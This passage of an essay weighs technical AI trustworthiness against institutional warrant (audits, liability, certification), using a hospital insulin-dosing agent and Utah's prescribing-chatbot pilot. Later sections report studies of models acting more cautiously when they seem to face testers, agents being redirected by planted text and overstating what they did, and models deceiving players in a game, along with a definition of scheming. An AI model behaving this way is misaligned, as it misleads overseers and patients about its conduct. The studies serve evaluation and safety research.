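# Technical trustworthiness and institutional warrant as targets for AI safety effort

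## The question and the two research programmes

Two research programmes aim to make it safe for people to rely on artificial intelligence (AI). One works on the models themselves to achieve technical trustworthiness, meaning that they behave safely and reliably even in conditions nobody tested. The other builds auditing, liability rules and certification to achieve institutional warrant, meaning that outsiders have good reason to rely on a system they cannot inspect. Both draw on limited money and labour, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

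Suppose a hospital is considering an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human help, to adjust its patients' insulin. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. The hospital might want a model that picks the right dose more often. Or it might want one that outsiders have tested, an insurer covers and a recognised body has certified, with a named person or company answerable for errors.

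### A better model, or someone to answer for it

Good evidence for dosing software already exists. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, a purpose-built tool recommended insulin doses for one group, and senior endocrinologists chose them for the other. Patients in the tool's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target blood-sugar range, against 73.6% in the physicians' group. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the tool as "not inferior" if the data ruled out its being more than 6 percentage points worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the tool met that criterion. Nobody in either group had a blood-sugar reading in the severely low range.

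A hospital would be rash to go from that result to an agent that writes its own orders. Physicians reviewed the tool's recommendations each morning and adopted 752 of 760. That high rate could mean that the tool was excellent or that the reviewers had stopped checking carefully, and the eight rejected doses never reached a patient. The trial also excluded pregnant patients and anyone with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, some of whom would be among the hardest patients to dose. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) treats the loss of case-by-case approval as a separate boundary. It defines five levels of clinical autonomy, from supplying information to managing a patient's care adaptively. An agent that changes doses within set limits, without a clinician approving each change, is at the fourth level, "bounded delegated action". The Shanghai tool was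 below that level because physicians reviewed its recommendations.

The tool also did only one job. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, covers such varied systems that it warns against treating "AI-assisted" as the name of a single technology. An agent built on a general-purpose model would be different again. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that finding from research by Doximity, a clinical AI company. But Doximity was promoting its own dose-checking tool, which did better than the general models in the same research. The hospital has little basis for deciding how far to discount the finding. An independent test would now help the hospital more than another improvement to the model.

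In a real case of the institutional approach, Utah has waived some of its rules so that a chatbot from the company Doctronic can renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the conditions. Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. The company must hold malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure itself, and must file monthly reports that the state audits. Only physicians may change doses, so the hospital's insulin agent could not operate under these terms.

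People arguing over the pilot want different things. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that accuracy claims "do not replace clinical judgment", that medicine also depends on accountability, and that small error rates do harm at scale. At 99.2% agreement, 10,000 renewals would produce 80 disagreements, though the clinician may be wrong in some of them. A status note in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from about three months after launch, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians were still authorising every request, so that record reflects the chatbot and a physician together.

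Insurance and a named physician also did not settle who had the authority to let software prescribe. The head of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and 11 board members asked the state to halt it (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

Better doses can come without better grounds for relying on the model, and vice versa. One hospital might use an excellent model that nobody outside the developer has examined. Its patients get good doses, but its managers cannot distinguish the model from a poor one with equally good sales material, and a patient who is harmed may find that nobody is obliged to pay compensation. Another hospital might use a mediocre model with a published error rate, full insurance and a certificate. Its managers know what they have bought and injured patients receive compensation, but more patients are injured,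 and compensation does not undo an overdose.

### What a frontier model is

The hospital's agent would probably run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model leaves the category as newer ones appear. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, sets no fixed threshold for computing power, and includes agents and robots built on frontier models.

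Such a model learns its behaviour through training rather than following a list of rules written by developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. A model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes enormous numbers of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. Useful patterns build up over many repetitions. In an image model, early layers may come to detect edges and later layers to combine them into faces. Developers then train the model further to shape how it behaves, a stage called post-training. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

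This process makes frontier models hard to inspect. In ordinary dosing software, a reviewer can find and check the line that lowers the dose for a patient with failing kidneys. A frontier model has no such line, because whatever it has learned about kidneys is spread across a vast number of weights. A person could read every weight and still be unable to predict the next dose.

People mostly learn about a model by testing it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the simplest evaluations, testers give the model tasks and score its answers. In red teaming, they look for ways to make it fail. An outside red team found potential vulnerabilities in Utah's pilot under adversarial use, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

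Test results are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap" and adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related experiment. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. With apparent employees of AI companies, the model's answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." The worry for the hospital is that a model may be more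 careful with its testers than with the nurses who use it.

### Auditing, liability and certification

An audit is an independent check of a company's safety claims, systems and practices by people with access the public lacks. An auditor might read internal test results, interview staff and repeat some of the tests, then publish a conclusion that the hospital can use without seeing the company's secrets.

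Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. It lets an injured patient seek compensation, and it gives whoever would have to pay a reason to prevent the injury.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. A hospital can ask for the certificate when it buys a product, so it does not have to assess every product from scratch.

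Most hospitals would buy from a company that builds on another developer's frontier model, which complicates both audits and liability. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. If a patient gets a wrong dose, the developer, the supplier and the hospital may each have contributed to the error.

Utah's officials have drafted one answer, which is not yet law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the text, which the state posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician's review would count as a health care provider and could be sued for malpractice. This includes the developer, and the wording may also cover a hospital that configures the system. A patient could recover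 the full amount from any one of the controllers. The draft would also stop anyone from presenting token checks as human oversight, such as reviewing only a sample of the outputs or using a clinician who has too little time to judge each one. The hospital would have to record, for every AI tool, which version it runs, which patients the tool covers and who is responsible when it fails.

### Who does the work at the end of 2026

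Many of the same organisations contribute to both programmes.

| Who | Work on the models | Work on grounds for relying on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company safety teams | Train, test and safeguard their own models | Publish safety plans and test results, and negotiate what outsiders may see |
| Academic groups | Study how models work and why they fail | Design audit methods and compare them with those of other industries |
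| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Test models before release and tell developers about faults | Supply findings that do not come from the company |
| Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Build tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Review companies' own risk assessments |
| Insurers | Little directly | Price the risk, refuse it or attach conditions to cover |
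| Standards bodies | Define methods of testing | Write the requirements that auditors and certifiers check |
| Legislators | Little directly | Decide who must test, report and pay |

Company teams still hold most of the information. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, and most of the commitments in them are voluntary.

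Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that developers fixed after the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found them in testing before release. But the same survey, which describes the field as of December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Assessments were mostly one-off, and evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Nine months later, Krywko still found no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, objected that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

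Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new and poorly understood, but Doctronic found a malpractice policy for its chatbot. Scope may explain the difference, since renewing a fixed list of common medicines is a much easier risk to describe than everything a frontier model might do for anyone who uses it.

Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that at least 47 American states were considering more than 250 bills on clinical AI. It argues that the federal process for approving medical devices suits static products, not systems that keep changing. California, New York and the European Union have rules aimed at frontier developers. The World Internet Conference's researchers assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but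 weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Countries that publish little may do more than the assessment could detect, but a hospital abroad could not rely on unpublished arrangements.

### Two questions about added effort

The hospital needs both good doses and good grounds for trusting them, so it gains little from asking which programme matters more in general. A funder or a researcher choosing a career has a narrower decision to make about where extra effort would do the most good, given what others are already doing. The answer depends on what is scarce and what would happen without that effort, so it could favour work on models even if institutions matter more overall, or the reverse.

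The other question is how each programme fails when AI capabilities rise quickly. Safety methods that worked on one generation of models may not work on the next, and institutions may certify a product that its developer later changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Which programme is the better investment may therefore depend on how quickly capabilities are rising.

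Some work serves both programmes, most clearly research on how to inspect models. A method that showed why a model chose a dose would help its developer correct a fault and help an auditor check the developer's account of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, partly for technical reasons, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund the missing research. In this area the institutional programme depends on technical results, so a budget that assigned each project to only one programme would undervalue the research.

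## Reliability, trustworthiness and warranted reliance

Getting more doses right and finding out whether the doses are right are separate achievements, and it takes three terms to keep them apart.

Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions of use, whether or not anyone knows the rate. An insulin-dosing agent that picks a safe dose for 99 in every 100 adults with uncomplicated type 2 diabetes is 99% reliable for those adults, but that figure does not apply to pregnant patients.

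Technical trustworthiness includes how a system behaves in conditions nobody tested. For example, a medical agent is more trustworthy if it alerts a doctor whenever a patient is unlike any in its training data.

Reliance on a system is warranted when the person or organization relying on it has good evidence or protection to justify doing so. Whether reliance is warranted therefore depends on who is relying as well as on the system. A developer that has run thousands of tests may have good grounds for using an agent, while a hospital that has seen only the sales brochure has almost none for using the same agent.

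### Four hard cases

A system may be reliable or not, and someone's reliance on it may be warranted or not. All four combinations are possible.

| | Reliance is warranted | Reliance is not warranted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is reliable | A protein-structure tool that sometimes invents structure, but marks doubtful regions with tested confidence scores | An accurate insulin agent that nobody outside its developer has examined |
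| The system is not reliable | An insulin agent that passed a rigorous certification and is unsafe anyway | A network with a high accuracy score that sorts faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" |

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes, sometimes gives a neat, compact shape to stretches of protein that have no fixed one. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that scientists can still rely on the results because they use a whole procedure, not only the component that draws the shape. Another part of the network, trained to predict errors, gives each region a confidence score. The developers checked that low scores pick out the shapeless regions, using proteins that were not in the drawing component's training data. A scientist who ignores the scores has much weaker grounds for believing the results, although the software is the same.

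If an insulin-dosing agent is reliable but nobody has examined it, nobody has reason to trust it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that users are rational to withhold trust from a system that has not demonstrated its reliability. A hospital that turns such an agent down therefore acts reasonably, though its patients may get worse doses as a result.

Suppose that a certifier with a good record tests a different agent for six months and finds nothing wrong. The agent then overdoses patients with a rare kidney condition that no test covered. The hospital's managers had good grounds for trusting the agent, but they were mistaken. Nobody has grounds that guarantee the truth about a system like this. The managers' warrant ends with the first reports of overdoses, because they could not reasonably keep relying on the certificate after that. They would never have had any warrant if the certifier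 had checked only paperwork and they could easily have found that out.

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to distinguish criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photos, some of people wanted for or convicted of crimes. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the original photos. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial traits, however well the network sorts photos. Whether the network is reliable depends on the task. It may be reliable at reproducing the labels in that collection, but its score is very poor evidence that it can recognise criminals.

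### Justified belief in an opaque system

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the idea to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's results.

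Their solution, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a person is justified in believing a computer's output if a reliable process produced it, one that tends to yield true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

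Under this rule alone, the unexamined insulin agent would no longer belong in the table. The agent is reliable, so anyone who believed its output would be justified, even if they knew nothing about the agent. Durán and Formanek avoid this result because, unlike Goldman, they also require a researcher who considers a method reliable to be able to give reasons for that judgment. They name four sources of such reasons.

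- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the underlying mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. In one comparison, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, though one put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher.
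- A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge of the subject and of the assumptions built into the program.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge because these methods rest on mathematics. They consider expert knowledge rather weak because experts can be idiosyncratic. They offer no way to measure the difference in strength, and they accept that the ranking can change. Climate scientists, for example, rely heavily on expert judgement because they have little data for validation.

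Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, but the four sources apply less well to frontier models than to simulations. Little can be verified, because no equation defines the correct answers. Validation is possible where outcomes can be measured, as with blood sugar. Agreement between several models is weaker evidence of reliability if their developers trained them on similar data, and a model's track record becomes weaker evidence with each update.

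Ramón Alvarado, a critic of the theory, argues that rigorous use of a system requires knowing how and why it fails, and that this is not generally possible with deep neural networks. *From Hallucination to Reliability* replies that users need only know when errors tend to occur, and enough about the subject to filter them out. This reply works well for proteins because biologists already knew a great deal about shapeless regions. But the paper concedes that filtering out errors this way may be impossible where comparable knowledge is lacking. An agent that does many kinds of work will often be used in such areas.

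Another difficulty arises when the user and the system disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism can settle such cases only if one side is demonstrably more reliable than the other, which is rare and hard to establish. The Shanghai insulin trial, for example, found the tool "not inferior" to senior endocrinologists, with a margin of error that ran from slightly worse to clearly better. That result gives a physician who would have chosen a different dose reason to consider the tool's dose, but it does not establish which of the two to use.

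### Why most users need a certifier

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that the whole process that ends in a person's belief must be reliable, and that Durán and Formanek assess the wrong thing. The same software can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. In Schmidt and Blatt's example, a police officer is steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, and the robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". Someone who helped build the robot will know that the label can be wrong, but the officer may take it as certain.

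They add that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays can act on that memory if a mistake would cost a small fine, but should check if a mistake would be disastrous.

A third objection is that most users, and nearly everyone a system affects, cannot use the four sources themselves. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and the officer cannot verify their work, compare rival models or judge which experts to believe. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that users and affected people can assess reliability only through a division of expert labour, in which certifiers test systems against recognised standards and other experts monitor the certifiers. Certifiers must also examine users' training. The robot's radiation map, for instance, was designed for solid radioactive sources, and an officer who did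 not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

This argument is persuasive about what users cannot do, but less reassuring about certifiers, who can pass on only the grounds they have. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give certifiers a "construction model" listing the main design choices, components, expected problems and steps taken against them. That may be enough for a robot assembled from known parts. The developer of a frontier model could also list its design choices, but could not say what the model has learned. Certification does not overcome this opacity, so its value still depends on technical methods for testing and inspection.

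Some researchers want grounds for relying on each answer as well as on the product. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that an accurate system must also communicate its limits, let users inspect and contest its answers, and treat users as people whose own knowledge counts. These conditions suit a doctor who has time to question a recommended dose, but they seem too demanding for a sedated patient, who relies on the same dose and cannot inspect it. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a certificate for a single recommendation, based on tests of how well it holds up when details of the case change. A dose that is right only for patients with healthy kidneys would get a lower grade than one right for everybody on the ward.

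### Does trust fall when the system gets worse?

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define warranted trust by its cause, because evidence may be available without influencing what people believe. On their account, people always trust a system to do something in particular, such as give correct doses or keep records private. They call this expectation a contract, even if it is unwritten. A person trusts the system if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy for that contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it.

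Trust in a reliable model can still be unwarranted if it is based on the model's well-designed interface. Good models and good interfaces often go together because rich developers can afford both. But a doctor who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust a much worse model behind the same screen.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a test of how much of people's trust in an AI system is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, make it worse or better, and then measure trust again. The more trust changes with the system's quality, the more of it was warranted.

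Physicians in the Shanghai trial adopted 99% of the tool's recommendations. To test whether physicians like these are still checking carefully, researchers could give them invented patient cases and include some clearly wrong doses among the recommendations. If the physicians still accepted 99%, their approval would be a very weak safeguard.

The test is less useful for rare failures, which users may never see. It also does not fit a hospital that relies on an agent because an insurer will cover the losses. That hospital has protection, which is a reason to rely, but its confidence would not fall if the agent got worse. (Whether liability makes people trust a system is a separate question.)

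When trust in a model comes from a certificate, the test of the certifier is whether the model would lose the certificate if it got worse. Jacovi and colleagues consider an evaluation trustworthy only if a system must be able to keep the contract in order to pass. No real evaluation of a frontier model meets that standard, so a buyer needs to know how often bad systems pass.

### Trust in institutions

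Unlike the officer and the physician, many people do not know when they are using a machine, and could not refuse if they did. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that the public is subject to AI more than it uses AI, and that nobody can assess every system that affects them. They argue that people can instead trust or distrust what they call "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that AI companies must follow and the bodies that enforce them, for which a company's good reputation is no substitute.

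Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that institutions depend on shared signs, norms and power. For AI, this would mean an agreed way to recognise a trustworthy system, visible penalties for breaking the rules, and auditors with the authority to impose them. Auditors need explanations of how a model works, but Knowles and Richards argue that giving such explanations to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people must check the model for themselves.

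The argument rests on sociological theory, so it is best read as a hypothesis about what the public would respond to. It is consistent with the dispute over Utah's prescribing chatbot, which had insurance and a named physician but lacked the backing of the state's medical licensing board, the kind of authority people look to. The argument's weakness is that visible signs of enforcement are easier to produce than enforcement itself. If auditors never refused anyone, people who saw only the auditors' seals would still trust what they certified, and that trust would be unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' test.

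Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that AI can be trustworthy only on an institutional model, if at all. In their view, earlier accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or reduce it to reliability, which would make a good hammer trustworthy. To avoid both results, they treat an AI system as something spread across the institution that uses it. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the case and publicly provides evidence of both. Technical work could supply the competence and perhaps some of the responsiveness, but somebody has to publish the evidence and, realistically, somebody else has to check it.

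Their claim covers only decisions about whether a person qualifies for a benefit or harm, such as a loan or parole. That would include choosing who gets a scarce treatment but probably not choosing an insulin dose, so the account is of limited help to the hospital.

### Is "trustworthy AI" a category mistake?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission expert group that wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. But he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", saying that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The argument is that trustworthiness requires the right motives, goodwill or a sense of moral obligation, and that AI systems have none of these.

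Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to a distinction between trust and reliance. A friend who lets you down may have betrayed you, while a shelf that breaks has only disappointed you. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson adds that there are people behind every AI system and that the law should hold them to account. Another critic, Mark Ryan, would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". The practical worry is that people who call a machine trustworthy may start to hold it responsible for harm instead of its makers.

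Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply that trust in AI is a different notion from trust between people, though the two share a core. In both, the trusting party is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome, and the trusted party must be more than reliable. The additional requirement is something like goodwill in people and a set of ethical features in AI, including fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the word "trustworthy" because "reliable" leaves these features out.

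Skin cancer detection, one of the examples Zanotti and colleagues use, supports them less than it seems to. Some systems have performed much worse on dark skin. That is unfair, but it is also a failure of reliability for those patients, and anyone who stated the conditions of use properly would have found it. Their other question, who is responsible when a diagnosis is wrong, goes beyond reliability, but the answer has to name a person or an organisation, which is what Bryson wanted. Zanotti and colleagues show that "trustworthy AI" can have a coherent meaning, and the critics are right about where responsibility lies. The choice between the two research programmes depends little on the word "trustworthy", since even Metzinger could accept that some models behave more safely than others and that some people have better grounds for relying on them.

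### What a certificate is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two programmes can affect the same risk. Suppose that 10% of AI systems on the market are unsafe, and that a certifier refuses 80% of the unsafe systems and passes 95% of the safe ones. About 2.3% of the certified systems would then be unsafe.

Of 10,000 systems, 1,000 are unsafe and 9,000 are safe. The certifier passes 200 of the unsafe ones and 8,550 of the safe ones. That makes 200 unsafe systems among 8,750 with certificates, or 2.3%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

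unsafe share among certified systems = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

Here p is the share of systems that are unsafe to begin with (0.10), s is the share of unsafe systems that the certifier refuses (0.80), and c is the share of safe systems that it passes (0.95).

Now suppose that technical research halves the share of unsafe systems, with or without a certifier.

| | Unsafe systems in use | Safe systems in use | Unsafe share |
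| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Research halves the unsafe share | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Certificate | 200 | 8,550 | 2.3% |
| Both | 100 | 9,025 | 1.1% |

With these numbers, certification leaves a smaller share of unsafe systems than the research does, but that depends on the certifier's skill. If the certifier refused only 55% of unsafe systems, 5% of certified systems would be unsafe, the same share as with the research. Nobody has established the true figures for frontier AI.

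With the certificate, a hospital can also identify which systems to avoid. The research halves the risk from a system chosen at random, but it doesn't help the hospital choose, and the hospital may not know the risk has fallen. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem across the industry, where companies have developed ways to reduce risk but not ways for outsiders to verify the results.

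Certification also keeps out safe systems, which the unsafe share does not show. The certifier wrongly refuses 450 safe systems at first. After the research it refuses 400 unsafe systems and 475 safe ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Developers could fairly complain, and might press for an easier test.

The calculation also leaves out what each programme costs and how much harm each unsafe system does. One unsafe system used in a thousand hospitals matters more than a hundred that nobody uses. The calculation assumes that hospitals buy only certified systems, that developers do not learn to pass the test without making their systems safer, and that the certifier's catch rate does not fall as models change.

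The figure of 1.1% also assumes that the research removes unsafe systems of every kind in equal proportion. If it removes only faults that the certifier would have caught anyway, the same 200 unsafe systems still get certificates, and 2.2% of certified systems are unsafe, hardly better than with the certificate alone. If it removes all the faults that the certifier misses, no unsafe system gets a certificate. Either kind of research halves the number of unsafe systems, so a funder choosing between two such projects would need to know which faults each one removes.

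## What technical trustworthiness consists of and how it is measured

Research that makes models safer can remove several different kinds of fault. For the insulin-dosing agent, technical trustworthiness has five main parts:

- Average accuracy: the share of cases in which the agent picks a safe dose.
- Consistency: whether it picks a safe dose again when a nurse enters the same case twice, or words it differently.
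- Calibrated uncertainty: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Robustness: whether it still works when someone tries to mislead it or when other software breaks.
- Pursuit of the intended goal: whether it is aiming at the patient's health, and not at something that merely earned high marks in training, such as a chart with no gaps in it.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any claim about reliability must also define failure, which for an agent includes unauthorised actions as well as wrong answers.

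### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how reliably models are right across repeated tries and variants of the same question. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate the chance that it would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of the four versions four times.

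| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

On the usual measure, Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. On the strict one it is 29 points behind.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. That seems a little generous, since about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% score would fall to about 70% when all sixteen answers to a question had to be right. It scored 92.4% because it tends to get the same few questions wrong every time. Testers can find repeatable errors more easily than random ones, but a hospital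 would not catch them by running the agent twice and comparing the answers.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

The gap is wider on long tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering work in unfamiliar codebases, with five attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 and every time on 15. Claude is therefore the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, and GPT-6 Astra for someone who needs the first attempt to be right. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of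 them every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of the subject, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent did every task five times, and the researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, and consistency hardly at all. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

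Part of that result may come from the scoring formula. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on the task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, as they intended. But if a model used to fail a hard task every time and now solves it half the time, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0 even though it has become more useful. Their finding that agents often fail to repeat tasks they can do does not depend on the formula, and the two coding studies support that finding.

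### Confidence that means something

If an agent reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred doses and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated. For its confidence to be useful, the agent must also be less confident about the doses it gets wrong than about those it gets right, a property called discrimination. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every dose is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a physician with time to check only ten doses choose which ten.

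Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Models from different developers also differ in how often they express doubt. On questions they failed in Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models hedged 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged on questions they got right, so the hedging may be useful caution or just a habit.

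### Attacks and ordinary trouble

Benchmarks usually test an agent in an environment that contains only what the task needs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) adds four hazards to tasks of this kind, which involve email, payments and other everyday apps: a request from someone other than the user to change the task, a record containing text meant to redirect the agent, a message requesting a change in an app unrelated to the task, and an error that doesn't show whether a command went through.

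With all four hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and the share of runs in which an agent overstated what it had done rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. The most damaging hazard was the request from someone else, which on its own made agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. In a hospital, that could be a note from a relative asking for a gentler dose. The ambiguous error could lead an agent to order insulin, see an error message and order it again, giving the patient two doses because the first order had gone through.

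Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most, with Claude Fable 5.1 dropping from 96.6% to 56.0%. This is true in percentage points, but a model that starts higher has more points to lose. Claude lost 42% of its earlier successes, while the 16 models together lost 55%. Capability seems to help without coming close to solving the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool failures well. The two results are compatible, because a clear timeout is easier to handle than a tool call that may or may not have worked. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it specifies which failures were tested.

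### Pursuing the intended goal

A model with the wrong goal could pass every test described so far. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, call it "scheming" when a model pursues such a goal while hiding its aims or abilities. They know of no evaluation that can show that a model tends to behave as intended. Evaluations can only find signs that it does not, so they compare testing to a background check, where a clean result is more reassuring the more thorough the search was.

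*Four Bridges* (2026) tested frontier models in a game in which one player knows something that the others do not. Every model deceived the other players without being told to, at an average rate of 73%. Because the game was built to bring out deception, it is poor evidence of how often a model would mislead a nurse. But the rates ranged from 6% to 100%, so models that may look alike on accuracy can differ widely in how often they deceive.

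### How developers try to build these properties

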